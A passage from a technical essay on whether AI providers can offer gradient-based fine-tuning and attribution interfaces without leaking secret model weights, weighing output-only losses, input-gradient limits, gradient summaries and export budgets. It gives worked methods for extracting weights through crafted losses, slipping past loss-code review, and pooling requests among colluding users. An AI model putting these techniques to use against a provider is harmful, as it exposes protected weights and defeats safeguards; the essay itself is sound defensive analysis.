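| (0, 1) | [[0, −1], [0, 3]] |
| Both in one batch, losses added | [[2, −1], [0.5, 3]] |

The layer's squared norm is the sum of the squares of every entry in W. The two losses add up to half of that, so the last gradient is W, even though the user never mentioned a weight.

Any other full set of linearly independent inputs works. The gradient for a batch is WC, where C is the sum of xxᵀ over the inputs. For the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), C is [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and the gradient is [[3, 1], [4, 3.5]]. The user calculates C from the inputs and multiplies the gradient on the right by C⁻¹ to get W.

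The user can't choose the inputs to a deeper layer, but can recover them with another activation loss. If the loss is the sum of the layer's outputs, every row of the gradient for its weight matrix W is the layer's input x.

Even if an interface limits users to a fixed menu of losses, including a single activation loss can disclose the weights. Random misdirection, for example, pushes a model's activations towards a random vector c. For one layer, the loss is essentially ½‖Wx − c‖², and its gradient is (Wx − c)xᵀ. A user who knows c and x can add cxᵀ to recover (Wx)xᵀ. A provider could allow this loss for training, but it couldn't safely return the parameter gradient.

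Running the loss on the user's computer, as Tinker does, has a further drawback here, because the server would have to send the activations to that computer. Fireworks AI does something similar by letting custom losses use "pooled hidden states", which are either the average of the model's internal vectors over a prompt or the vector for the last token. This is harmless for a public model, but if the model is secret, a user who received a linear layer's inputs and outputs could solve for its weights without any gradients. One pooled vector per prompt reveals much less, but still more than log-probabilities alone.

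### Could the provider review the loss code instead?

If the provider keeps activations on its own server, the user's loss has to run there too, and the provider needs some way to decide which losses to accept. A person or a program could review the code. Rejecting any code that refers to parameters would stop ½‖θ‖², but it would miss the activation loss above. That loss looks like a routine penalty on large activations and returns W only because of the inputs, so a reviewer would have to examine the data as well.

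An automatic test could help catch losses that use the weights directly. Before running a loss that should depend only on outputs, the server could replace the log-probabilities with fixed copies and calculate the gradient. If the loss uses the weights only through the outputs, this gradient is zero. If someone has added λ·½‖θ‖², the gradient is λθ, however small λ is. The same test would catch fourth powers and other variants.

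A user could still get around the test if the code can read weights as plain numbers. Suppose the first weight is 0.8 and the code uses it as a coefficient, making the loss 0.8ℓ₁. The software treats 0.8 as a constant, so the gradient is zero when the log-probabilities are fixed, and the loss passes the test. But the returned gradient is 0.8 times the gradient of ℓ₁, so the user can learn the weight by requesting the gradient of ℓ₁ separately and comparing the two.

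Logging can also disclose weights. On both services, a custom loss function returns a set of named numbers, called metrics, alongside the loss. Metrics are harmless when the function runs on the user's computer and receives only log-probabilities. If it ran on the server with access to the weights, the user could return a weight as each metric.

No reviewer can close every gap of this kind by reading code. Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it computes a forbidden quantity. A cautious reviewer can reject everything unfamiliar, but that would restrict original research the most.

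An interface that never passes the weights to the loss function is the better default, because it avoids these problems and a provider can build it without understanding every loss a researcher might invent. Review makes more sense for exceptions, such as a researcher who needs a penalty on the weights and is content to see only the trained model's answers. The reviewer then only has to check what leaves the server.

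### Which research does an output-only rule allow?

Under this restriction, researchers can still use preference losses, reward losses and some less common ones. Thinking Machines gives the example of a multiple-choice question where the loss compares only the four answer letters and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The loss function also receives the whole batch, so it can compare averages between groups of examples, as Goyal and colleagues' unfairness term did.

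Losses that compare whole probability distributions are harder to support. One way to train a model to imitate another is to match the other's probabilities for every possible token at each position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text of 1,000 positions, the server would have to send 100 million log-probabilities and receive as many derivatives. Tinker lets the user pick several candidate tokens at each position, which is enough for the multiple-choice loss.

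Researchers can no longer penalize the weights, for example by adding the sum of their absolute values to the loss to push them towards zero. They also can't penalize a model's input gradients, a method that can make its answers less sensitive to small changes in the input. Nor can they use methods that train on internal representations, such as latent adversarial training and random misdirection.

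Restricting the loss also rules out pruning objectives. Pruning removes weights that a model can do without. One way to find them is to multiply each weight by a mask value, starting at 1, and measure how the loss changes with the mask. By the chain rule, the derivative for each mask value is the weight times its ordinary derivative. The three-parameter model from the introduction has weights (3, 0.5, 1) and gradient (2, 12, 2), so its mask gradient is (6, 6, 2). Dividing each entry of the mask gradient by the matching entry of the ordinary gradient recovers the weights. A provider that returns parameter gradients therefore can't safely offer mask gradients too.

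Researchers can replace some of what they lose under these restrictions. For example, they can keep a model's behaviour close to the original by penalising how far its log-probabilities drift from those of a frozen copy. This penalty needs only outputs, and Fireworks AI includes one in its example code, but the weights may still move a long way. In Che and colleagues' unlearning tests, a loss on output probabilities did nearly as well overall as one on activations. Researchers who want to study the weights or activations themselves have no such substitute.

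Redwood Research thinks most machine-learning research and engineering inside AI companies, perhaps the vast majority, could plausibly continue without access to the weights of powerful models. Some of this work would use an interface like Tinker's. Other work, such as pre-training research, could use small models or early versions that aren't dangerous. The main exception it names is research on model internals.

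That exception is much larger for outside safety researchers than for company staff. Interpretability was the largest research area in Bucknall and Trager's study. An output-only interface would suit most alignment researchers, who mainly fine-tune models, but it would prevent much of the interpretability work.

### Does restricting the loss make the gradient safe to return?

Restricting the loss stops a user from getting the whole model in one reply, but every parameter gradient of an ordinary loss still gives equations for the weights. Those equations can be easier to solve if the user is free to choose any loss that depends only on the output. In the three-parameter model, the user can use the output y as the loss. For the input 2, the gradient for u, v and b is (2v, h, 1), or (1, 6, 1). The first entry gives v = 0.5, and the second gives h = 6, so u = 3. The output is 4, so b = 4 − 0.5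 × 6 = 1.

In a language model, the user can set the derivatives for all but one token to zero and get the gradient of that token's log-probability alone, whatever the batch size. A menu with token weights of 0 or 1 has the same weakness unless the provider limits how many weights the user may set to 0.

The same problem arises when a service returns a trained model, even if it returns no gradients. Redwood Research points out that an interface like Tinker's could easily train all of a model's weights, and Together AI's *API Reference*, for a server compatible with Tinker's software, already lists full-weight sessions as well as adapters. If a service trained all the weights of a secret model and let users download the change in weights after one step of plain gradient descent, the users would in effect have the parameter gradient. Redwood's list of remaining risks includes hacked servers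 and users who secretly train a model to misbehave, but not this risk.

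## How much do input gradients alone reveal?

A provider could also limit a gradient interface by keeping every parameter gradient on its own servers and sending the user only the input gradient. This stops the direct copy, because the squared norm doesn't depend on the input, so its input gradient is zero. In the three-parameter model from the introduction, the task loss had an input gradient of 3. Adding λ·½‖θ‖² to that loss changes the parameter gradient, but the input gradient stays at 3 for any λ.

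The provider still has to restrict the loss. If the loss function can read the weights, a user can write one that multiplies each input entry by a different weight and adds up the products. For the weights (0.8, −1.5, 0.3), this loss is 0.8x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.3x₃, and its input gradient is (0.8, −1.5, 0.3). In the introduction's hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters, the input gradient for a 100-token prompt has 409,600 entries, so about 17,100 replies could together contain every weight.

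Losses on activations are also unsafe. In the two-layer example with W = [[2, −1], [0.5, 3]], the first neuron's value before any activation function is 2x₁ − x₂, so its input gradient is (2, −1), the first row of W. Once the user has every row of the first layer, they can move on to the second, where each neuron's input gradient is a combination of first-layer rows with that neuron's weights as the coefficients. An interface that returns input gradients therefore also needs an output-only loss. Even then, what it discloses depends heavily on the model.

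### One reply for a linear model

The input gradient of a linear model, f(x) = w·x, is w at every x. As Milli and colleagues point out, a single reply therefore reveals the whole model.

The input gradient also reveals the weights of logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns w·x into a probability with the function σ. The gradient is f(1 − f)·w, where f is the predicted probability. For w = (0.8, −1.5, 0.3) and the input (1, 0, 0), the prediction is 0.69 and the gradient is (0.171, −0.321, 0.064). Dividing the gradient by 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.214, gives w. A bias doesn't appear separately in the gradient, but the user can work it out from the prediction. For a model with 784 input values, a user without gradients would need 784 predictions to find the weights.

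### Gradients jump when a neuron switches on

Milli and colleagues then analysed networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons and no biases:

f(x) = w₁·max(0, A₁·x) + … + w_h·max(0, A_h·x)

Here Aᵢ is the list of weights coming into neuron i, and wᵢ is the weight on its output. Neuron i contributes wᵢAᵢ to the input gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off. The gradient is therefore constant until a neuron switches on or off, and then it jumps by that neuron's contribution.

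The two-layer example becomes a network of this kind if a ReLU follows W and the output weights are 1 and 2:

| Input | Neurons that are on | Input gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1) | First | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0) | Both | (3, 5) |
| (0, 1) | Second | (1, 6) |
| (−1, 0) | Neither | (0, 0) |

Only the first neuron switches between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Subtracting the gradients at these two points gives (2, −1), which is that neuron's incoming weights. Only the second neuron switches between (1, −1) and (1, 0), and the difference is (1, 6), twice its incoming weights of (0.5, 3).

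In a larger network, many neurons might switch between two inputs. The algorithm by Milli and colleagues picks a random line through the input space and runs a binary search along it. It checks the gradient at the midpoint, keeps a half in which the gradient changes, and repeats until the two ends are so close that probably only one neuron switches between them. Then it continues along the line to find the next neuron.

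Each subtraction gives wᵢAᵢ or its negative, and doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. The algorithm determines this with 2h predictions. In the example, the dot products of the two differences with the input (2, 1) are 3 and 8. The network's output at that input is 11, which is possible only if both neurons are active and both add to the output.

### How many requests does this take?

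Milli and colleagues proved that their algorithm succeeds with high probability after O(h log h) requests, each of which returns a gradient and a prediction. The number of requests therefore grows at most in proportion to h log h. This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d, because each reply gets longer as d grows.

That is close to the fewest requests possible. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 78,500 weights, and each reply contains 785 numbers, so fewer than 100 replies cannot determine the weights in general. A user who received only predictions would need on the order of 78,500 replies.

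The proof makes three assumptions about the incoming weights:

- Each Aᵢ has length 1.
- No two of them are collinear.
- All of them are linearly independent.

Anyone can rewrite a network to satisfy the first two conditions without changing its outputs, but the third rules out any hidden layer with more neurons than the network has inputs. Milli and colleagues left open whether the result extends to deeper networks.

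The algorithm also doesn't recover the provider's exact weights. For the second neuron, it finds only the product of the output weight and the incoming weights, (1, 6). This fits an output weight of 2 with incoming weights (0.5, 3), but also an output weight of 1 with incoming weights (1, 6). Parameter gradients would distinguish the two, but further input gradients can't, because they are the same for any two networks with the same outputs. This ambiguity gives the provider little protection, since the user still has a model that behaves identically.

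### Training a copy on the gradients

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a new model to match the original's predictions and input gradients, and compared it with one trained on predictions alone. The originals were image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories).

| Original model | Accuracy of the copy | Requests with gradients | Requests with predictions only |
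| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 95% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Same as the original | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 75% | About a tenth as many | |

The saving was about a thousandfold for a one-layer model, a hundredfold for the small convolutional networks, and tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, which are much deeper. This suggests that input gradients help less as models become more complex, although these are only a few models, all tiny by current standards.

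Gradients helped more when the attacker had no suitable images. With random noise as input, 10 gradient requests were enough to train an MNIST copy to 84% accuracy, whereas 10,000 predictions gave only 71%. Knowing the architecture sometimes mattered. Gradients still cut the number of requests needed tenfold when a VGG11 network imitated ResNet-18, but helped very little when a ResNet-18 network imitated VGG11.

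Averaging the gradients gave practically no protection. SmoothGrad, a method for producing cleaner saliency maps, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. Milli and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best maps, and the copied models learned about as quickly as from raw gradients. This makes sense because the noise is added to the input, not to the returned gradient. For a linear model, the gradient is w at every noisy copy of the input, so the average is exactly w.

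None of these experiments shows that anyone recovered the original weights. A copy with 95% accuracy may make different mistakes from the original. Agreement with the original, often called fidelity, is a stricter test. But Biswas and colleagues warned that even this doesn't prove the weights match. The right test depends on what the provider fears. A competitor may be satisfied with an accurate copy, while someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards by editing its weights needs something much closer to the original.

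### What later attacks through explanations found

Another *SoK* paper, by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), reviewed 25 attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers. Thirteen of them tried to copy the model. The closest successor to Milli and colleagues' method was MEGEX, which uses input gradients to copy an image classifier without any of its training data. On CIFAR-10, MEGEX reached 81% accuracy with 2.5 million requests, compared with 20 million for an attack that used only predictions. With 20 million requests, MEGEX reached 92%.

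MEGEX also complicates the finding about SmoothGrad, because averaged gradients helped its attack on two simpler image sets but were less effective on CIFAR-10. Processing the gradient may therefore offer some protection for harder tasks. Other ways of altering the explanations had little effect. In one study in the review, perturbing them changed the attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

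Oksuz and colleagues warn against crediting all of an attack's success to explanations. The right comparison is with an attack by the same attacker, using the same data and number of requests but no explanations. Many of the studies changed the attack method when they added explanations. The review also found little mature research on attacks that use explanations of text models, so the tenfold savings above are weak evidence of what would happen with a language model.

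### Can users work out input gradients from outputs?

Even when an interface withholds input gradients, a caller can sometimes work them out from predictions. In the ReLU example, the output is 3 at (1, 0), 3.03 at (1.01, 0) and 3.05 at (1, 0.01). Dividing the two increases by 0.01 gives the input gradient, (3, 5). For a model with d inputs, this method takes d + 1 predictions per gradient, so returning the gradient directly mostly saves the caller requests.

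*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) built a full attack on this principle. The researchers treated the network's weights like the secret key of a cipher and looked for inputs at which exactly one neuron switches on or off. The change in slope there reveals the neuron's incoming weights up to a common factor. After recovering one layer, they removed its effect mathematically and attacked the next. They extracted a network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million predictions. On any input, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003.

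The hardest part of earlier attacks was finding each neuron's sign, which required trying every combination in a layer. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced this search, mainly with a method that nudges the input so that one neuron's value changes a lot and the others' change little. The change reaches the output only if the neuron is on, because otherwise the ReLU blocks it. In a network with 1.2 million weights, they found the signs for eight layers of 256 neurons in about half an hour on 256 processor cores.

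That result is weaker than it may sound, because *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction* started with the magnitudes of the weights already known. *Navigating the Deep* explains that nobody could then recover those magnitudes beyond the third layer in practice. The attack in *Navigating the Deep* completed every step on networks with eight hidden layers, but each layer had only eight neurons. On one measure, its relative error was below 0.04% for 73% of the input space.

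Two attacks from 2026 need less information. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* finds the width of each layer by trying one neuron, then two, and so on, until the equations show that the number is right. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) uses only the predicted label, such as "7", without any score.

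| Work | Hidden layers | Approximate parameters | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,000 | All weights, up to symmetries |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 of 256 | 1.2 million | Signs only |
| *Navigating the Deep* | 8 of 8 | 7,000 to 25,000 | Almost all weights |
| *Without Known Architecture Assumption* | 2 of 64 | 55,000 | All weights and the architecture |
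| Ito and colleagues | 4 or 6 of 16 | 14,000 | A copy that gives the same label over 98% of the time |

An interface that returned input gradients would make most of these attacks easier, especially if the service rounds its outputs. In bfloat16, the outputs 3.03 and 3.05 become 3.03125 and 3.046875, so the estimated gradient is (3.13, 4.69) instead of (3, 5). A service that returned the gradient directly could represent 3 and 5 exactly. Most published attacks on outputs assume 64-bit arithmetic, so the extra precision could help an attacker more than needing fewer requests would.

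Gradients for several outputs disclose more than the gradient for one. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, studied how all the outputs' gradients change when one neuron switches. Suppose the ReLU example had a second output, connected to the first neuron by a weight of 3. When that neuron switches on, the first output's gradient changes by (2, −1) and the second's by (6, −3). Both changes point in the direction of the neuron's incoming weights, so the user has two measurements of that direction. The ratio between the changes, 1 to 3, is also the ratio between the neuron's outgoing weights. Abad and colleagues found that combining the outputs improved estimates of the incoming weights, particularly in 32-bit arithmetic, but they don't claim that the information about outgoing weights makes complete attacks stronger.

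### How far is this from a large language model?

The largest network in the table with fully recovered weights has about 100,000 parameters, so a model with 70 billion is 700,000 times larger. Size isn't the only obstacle. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, gave five reasons why the ReLU attacks don't scale to commercial language models, and an input-gradient interface would weaken some of them:

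- Language models take tokens, and a user can't increase a word by 0.01. With returned gradients, the user doesn't have to. But the user still can't search along a line for the point where a neuron switches, unless the service accepts arbitrary embedding vectors in place of text.
- Many language models use smooth activation functions, which have no sharp switching point. Returned gradients don't change that.
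- Attention, normalisation and residual connections (which add a block's input to its output) break the simple layer-by-layer equations. Returned gradients don't restore them.
- The models are orders of magnitude larger. Longer replies help, but only a little.
- Commercial services give outputs of limited precision. Returned gradients avoid the error that comes from subtracting rounded outputs.

Given the first point, providers can take the simple precaution of accepting only text. This would rule out the embedding attacks in Che and colleagues' study, which feed the model vectors that don't correspond to any word. The second obstacle may be weakening, since *Without Known Architecture Assumption* cites a CRYPTO 2026 paper on extracting networks with non-linear activations.

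Dividing the number of weights by the number of values in each reply gives a rough lower limit on the requests needed to recover the weights. For the model with 7 billion parameters, a user sending 100-token prompts and receiving no other useful output would need at least about 17,100 input gradients at the same precision as the weights. The loss that multiplied inputs by weights required the same number, but each entry of its reply was a weight. With an output-only loss, each entry depends on billions of weights, and nobody has published a way to solve the resulting equations for a large transformer.

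This makes input gradients far safer than parameter gradients for keeping a language model's exact weights secret, but it doesn't show how much they could speed up training an imitation.

### What counts as the input of a language model?

A language model passes its embedded tokens through many layers, then multiplies the last hidden state s at each position by an output matrix U to get the logits. A developer might think of any of these values as the "input" to the rest of the model. A gradient with respect to a value near the output passes through few layers, so the weights of those layers are easier to recover from it.

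The last hidden state is the extreme case. The logits are Us, so the logit for token i is Uᵢ·s, where Uᵢ is the i-th row of the matrix. Its derivative with respect to s is Uᵢ. Suppose a model has three tokens and the output matrix

U = [[1, 2], [0, −1], [3, 1]]

The second token's logit has the gradient (0, −1) at the last hidden state, whatever the prompt. Three requests return the whole matrix.

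A user could recover the whole unembedding matrix U for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens in 100 requests. The last hidden state at each position affects only the logits at that position, so the user could add up the logits of 1,000 different tokens, one at each of 1,000 positions, and get 1,000 rows of U in one reply. If the interface offered only log-probabilities, each gradient would be Uᵢ minus an average of all the rows. Subtracting two gradients from the same position gives the difference between two rows, so the user would learn U except for one unknown vector added to every row.

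Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used only model outputs, not gradients, to recover the output layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage. Their attack works because s is much shorter than the list of logits. If s has 2,048 entries, at most 2,048 of the logit lists can be linearly independent, however many prompts are used. Counting the independent lists gave the hidden sizes of the two models, 1,024 and 2,048, and a standard matrix decomposition gave U multiplied by an unknown square matrix. They proved that outputs alone can't determine U exactly if the model has residual connections. Gradients at the last hidden state would give the rows of U that outputs can't, so a provider shouldn't include that state in its definition of an input. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond this layer.

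The other end of the model has a similar problem. Software often represents a token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix picks out the token's embedding. If δ is the gradient with respect to that embedding, the chain rule makes the gradient for the j-th one-hot entry

Eⱼ·δ

where Eⱼ is the embedding of token j. For three tokens with embeddings (1, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and δ = (0.5, 2), the one-hot gradient is (0.5, 3, 5.5).

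A user who receives both δ and the one-hot gradient for a position gets one linear equation for each token's embedding. If embeddings have length 4,096, the user needs 4,096 linearly independent values of δ to solve for the entire embedding matrix. Each position in a prompt supplies one value, so 41 prompts of 100 tokens could be enough. If the service withholds δ, the one-hot gradients still disclose the embedding matrix up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix, for the same reason that logits disclose U. Some language models use the same matrix for the embeddings and U, so in those models either leak would disclose both.

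Under the safest definition of input gradients, the service therefore accepts text and returns gradients with respect to the embedded tokens, but not with respect to one-hot vectors or later hidden states. These gradients pass through every layer of the model before the user sees them.

### Which research can continue?

Researchers can do saliency analysis almost as usual with input gradients alone. They can score each token by the length of its embedding gradient, which requires nothing else from the provider. Another common version multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, and the server would have to do that multiplication because the embedding is secret.

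Gradient-guided prompt search also remains possible, but not if the service returns only δ. The search has to estimate how much the loss would change if another token replaced the current one. For the three tokens above, replacing the third with the first changes the loss by about 0.5 − 5.5 = −5. Both 0.5 and 5.5 are one-hot gradients, so the researcher would need either those gradients or the embedding matrix. The server could instead rank the replacements and return the names of the most promising ones, without their scores. The researcher would then test them with ordinary requests. The names still reveal some information about the embeddings, but much less than the scores would.

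Interpretability researchers lose more under these restrictions. Defining the input narrowly rules out attribution patching, and restricting the loss to the model's outputs rules out feature visualisation. Researchers also lose parameter attribution, which scores individual weights by how much they matter to an answer and so needs derivatives with respect to those weights.

Input gradients don't contain enough information to compute influence functions either. In the three-parameter model, the inner product of two examples' parameter gradients was 58.5. Doubling u to 6 and halving v to 0.25 leaves every output and every input gradient unchanged, but raises the inner product to about 219. A training step on one example would then reduce the loss on the other nearly four times as much.

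## Is it safe to return only summaries of gradients?

Influence functions compare gradients with billions of entries, but the researcher ends up with one number per training example. A provider could compute the gradients on its own servers and return only that number, or some other short summary. In the three-parameter model, the two examples with gradients (2, 12, 2) and (0.75, 4.5, 1.5) give:

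| Summary | Result | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm of the whole gradient | 12.33 and 4.80 | Measuring how strongly each example would change the model |
| Norm for each layer | 2 and 12.17 for the first example | Testing whether a model trained on an example |
| Inner product | 58.5 | Estimating how training on one example affects another |
| Cosine similarity | 0.988 | The same comparison, without the effect of gradient size |
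| Projection onto (1, 1, −1) | 12 and 3.75 | Storing gradients cheaply for later comparisons |
| Influence score | Depends on the curvature of the loss | Estimating the effect of removing a training example |
| Batch average | (1.375, 8.25, 1.75) | Comparing one set of data with another |

The batch average has as many entries as the model has parameters, so a provider should treat it as a full gradient. The other summaries are much shorter.

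An influence score is qᵀH⁻¹g, where q is the gradient of the behaviour under study, g is a training example's gradient, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If H were diagonal with entries 1, 4 and 1, the server would divide the three products in the inner product (1.5, 54 and 3) by those entries before adding them. The score would then be 18, compared with 58.5 for the inner product.

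*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes two simpler methods that leave out the curvature. TracIn adds up inner products from several training checkpoints, weighting each by the learning rate. LESS ranks examples by cosine similarity, so that an answer's length doesn't affect the ranking by changing the size of its gradient, and selects the top 5% for fine-tuning.

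Norms can also reveal private information about the training data. Some attacks use per-layer norms to work out whether the data included a particular example, as Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025) note in *Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*.

### Comparing gradients after a random projection

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compares gradients without storing them in full. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix with one column for each number to be kept. Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed that this will probably change the inner products between gradients very little.

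Columns of random signs show why this works:

| Column | First gradient | Second gradient | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1) | 16 | 6.75 | 108 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 12 | 3.75 | 45 |
| (1, −1, 1) | −8 | −2.25 | 18 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 12 | 5.25 | 63 |

Any one product is a poor estimate of the inner product, but their average is exactly 58.5 because the four columns cover every pattern of three signs, counting a pattern and its reverse as the same. With random columns the average is approximate and improves as the number of columns grows. Four columns save nothing in a model with three parameters, but a few thousand save a great deal in a model with billions.

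TRAK, which draws its columns from a normal distribution, has five steps:

1. Treat the model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values, so that each example's gradient acts as its list of features.
2. Project the gradients.
3. Calculate a score for each training example from φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀQ. Here φ is the projected gradient of the output under study, Φ contains those of the training examples, and Q contains 1 − p for each example, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer.
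4. Average over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Set small scores to zero.

Park and colleagues tested the scores by training models on random halves of the data and checking how well the scores predicted the changes in output. On an image task and a text task, TRAK could match a method that needs thousands of trained models, and it ran 100 to 1,000 times as fast. The fourth step would be expensive for a provider with a large model, but Park and colleagues say that checkpoints from a single training run can replace the separate models.

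### How short can a useful summary be?

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient of one training example takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, reduced such gradients to less than 16 kilobytes. Their method keeps only the sign of each projected number, plus one scale for each weight matrix. On models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage, judged by how well each reproduced the influence rankings from uncompressed gradients.

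Scale isn't a major obstacle either. *LoRIF* (2026) computed reusable influence scores for a 70-billion-parameter model over 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, and the software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) runs several methods on 110-billion-parameter models.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) applied a simplified version of LoRIF to emergent misalignment, a safety problem in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers. Chance would be 50%, and a random insecure example had a gradient more similar to those of the harmful answers than a random secure example did 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model.

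They then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and removed the 20% that best matched unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of a gradient-guided prompt attack by up to 22%. The method stores 64 numbers per layer for each example, but a researcher repeating the filtering needs only the list of examples to remove.

### Getting weights out of a summary

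A short summary can still disclose weights if the user may write any loss. Take

L = ½(θᵢ + c)²

Its derivative is θᵢ + c with respect to the chosen parameter and zero with respect to all the others, so the norm of the gradient is |θᵢ + c|. For the weights (0.8, −1.5, 0.3) and c = 10, a request about the second weight returns 8.5, and subtracting 10 gives −1.5. Without c, the norm would be 1.5 and the user wouldn't know the weight's sign.

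Extracting a model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 billion requests at one weight per request. Returning per-layer norms speeds this up, because the user can put one such term in the loss for each norm and recover several weights per request. If the service returns a norm for each of 560 equally large weight matrices, 125 million requests are enough.

An inner product can disclose a weight just as directly. The loss θ₂ has the gradient (0, 1, 0), and the squared-norm loss has the gradient θ, so the inner product of the two gradients is θ₂, which is −1.5.

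How a user can recover a weight from projected gradients depends on who chooses the projection matrix. If the user can choose a column c, projecting the squared-norm gradient gives the inner product c·θ, and c = (0, 1, 0) again picks out the second weight. If the server draws the matrix once and keeps it secret, the user can still recover that weight by submitting two losses and dividing the results. Suppose the secret column is (0.5, −2, 1). The loss θ₂ returns −2, and the loss ½θ₂², whose gradient is (0, −1.5, 0), returns 3. Dividing 3 by −2 gives the second weight, −1.5.

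Using a new secret matrix for every request prevents this. If the matrix's entries are normally distributed, the projections of several gradients reveal nothing beyond the gradients' norms and inner products. But those are enough to read out weights, as described above. Researchers also can no longer compare gradients from separate requests.

Restricting the loss to the model's outputs makes it much harder to recover weights from gradient summaries, although it doesn't protect a tiny model. The three-parameter model gives 4 for the input 2 and 7 for the input 4, so uv = 1.5 and b = 1. With the output as the loss, the squared norm of the gradient at the input 2 is 1 + 4(u² + v²) = 38, so u² + v² = 9.25. If u and v are positive, they must be 3 and 0.5, in either order. If the interface also returns per-layer norms, the first layer's norm is 2v = 1, so v = 0.5 and u = 3. In a large model, each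 norm gives one equation with billions of unknowns, and a short search of the literature found no attack that solves such equations.

### Counting bits

A reply can't disclose more information than it contains, however the user writes the loss. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each holds 1.12 trillion bits. A million 32-bit replies contain 32 million bits, or about 0.003% of that. A user who receives them can distinguish at most 2 to the power of 32 million sets of weights, even if they choose each request after seeing the earlier replies.

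An export budget, which limits the total information that leaves the server, is therefore a stronger safeguard than a check on the loss. The provider doesn't have to understand the user's code, but it must count everything the code can influence, including error messages and running times.

Milli and colleagues used a similar argument to estimate the fewest requests that could recover a network, but they counted numbers instead of bits. A budget should count bits, because a user can pack several weights into one number. If c is large enough, the gradient of the loss ½(100θ₁ + θ₂ + c)² has norm (100θ₁ + θ₂ + c) multiplied by a factor the user knows. For the weights 0.8 and −1.5, the user divides by the factor, subtracts c and gets 78.5. These weights have one decimal place, so 100θ₁ is a multiple of 10. The closest is 80, which gives θ₁ = 0.8 and leaves −1.5 for θ₂. In general, a 32-bit answer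 can hold two 16-bit weights, and a 64-bit answer can hold four.

A limit on the number of answers would also treat a single norm like a projection with 4,096 numbers, which has 131,072 bits at 32 bits each. The choice of output makes an enormous difference:

| What leaves the server | Bits | Share of the 70-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The top 100 of 3.8 million examples, with scores | 5,400 | Under 0.000001% |
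| Keep or remove, for 939,343 examples | 940,000 | 0.00008% |
| One 32-bit score for each of a million examples | 32 million | 0.003% |
| A 16-kilobyte compressed gradient for each of a million examples | 128 billion | 11% |
| One full gradient at 16 bits | 1.12 trillion | 100% |

A provider that follows Heo and colleagues should therefore keep the compressed gradients on the server and return only the scores.

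The number of bits returned sets a maximum on how much they can reveal about the weights, and ordinary outputs reveal far less. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a chat service passes 1.12 trillion bits after about 67 billion tokens. Its users still don't have the weights, because they couldn't make the replies contain them. A user who can write any loss can make every returned bit carry information about the weights, so a strict budget matters most for that user.

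### When is a small share too much?

The figure of 0.003% assumes that the user has to learn all 16 bits of every weight. If a compressed copy with 4 bits per weight works almost as well, the user needs just 280 billion bits, and a million answers still cover only 0.011% of them.

The share grows much more if the user already has most of the model. Suppose the developer made the model by adding a secret low-rank adapter to public weights. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 entries, or about 2.1 million bits. A million answers could disclose the adapters for 15 such matrices.

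A user can also use the whole budget to extract the most valuable part. If the loss function could access a small safety classifier with a million 16-bit weights, half of the 32-million-bit budget would be enough to copy it.

Colluding users can combine their budgets. About 35,000 people with a million answers each could obtain the whole 70-billion-parameter model. The provider therefore needs a total limit for the model as well as a limit for each user, and neither should reset every month. A new checkpoint should share the old one's budget if most of its weights have barely changed.

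### Does adding noise help?

Suppose the provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every norm, and a typical weight is about 0.02. One reply reveals little about the weight. But averaging n replies with independent noise divides the standard deviation by √n, so 2,500 repeats reduce it to 0.002, a tenth of the weight.

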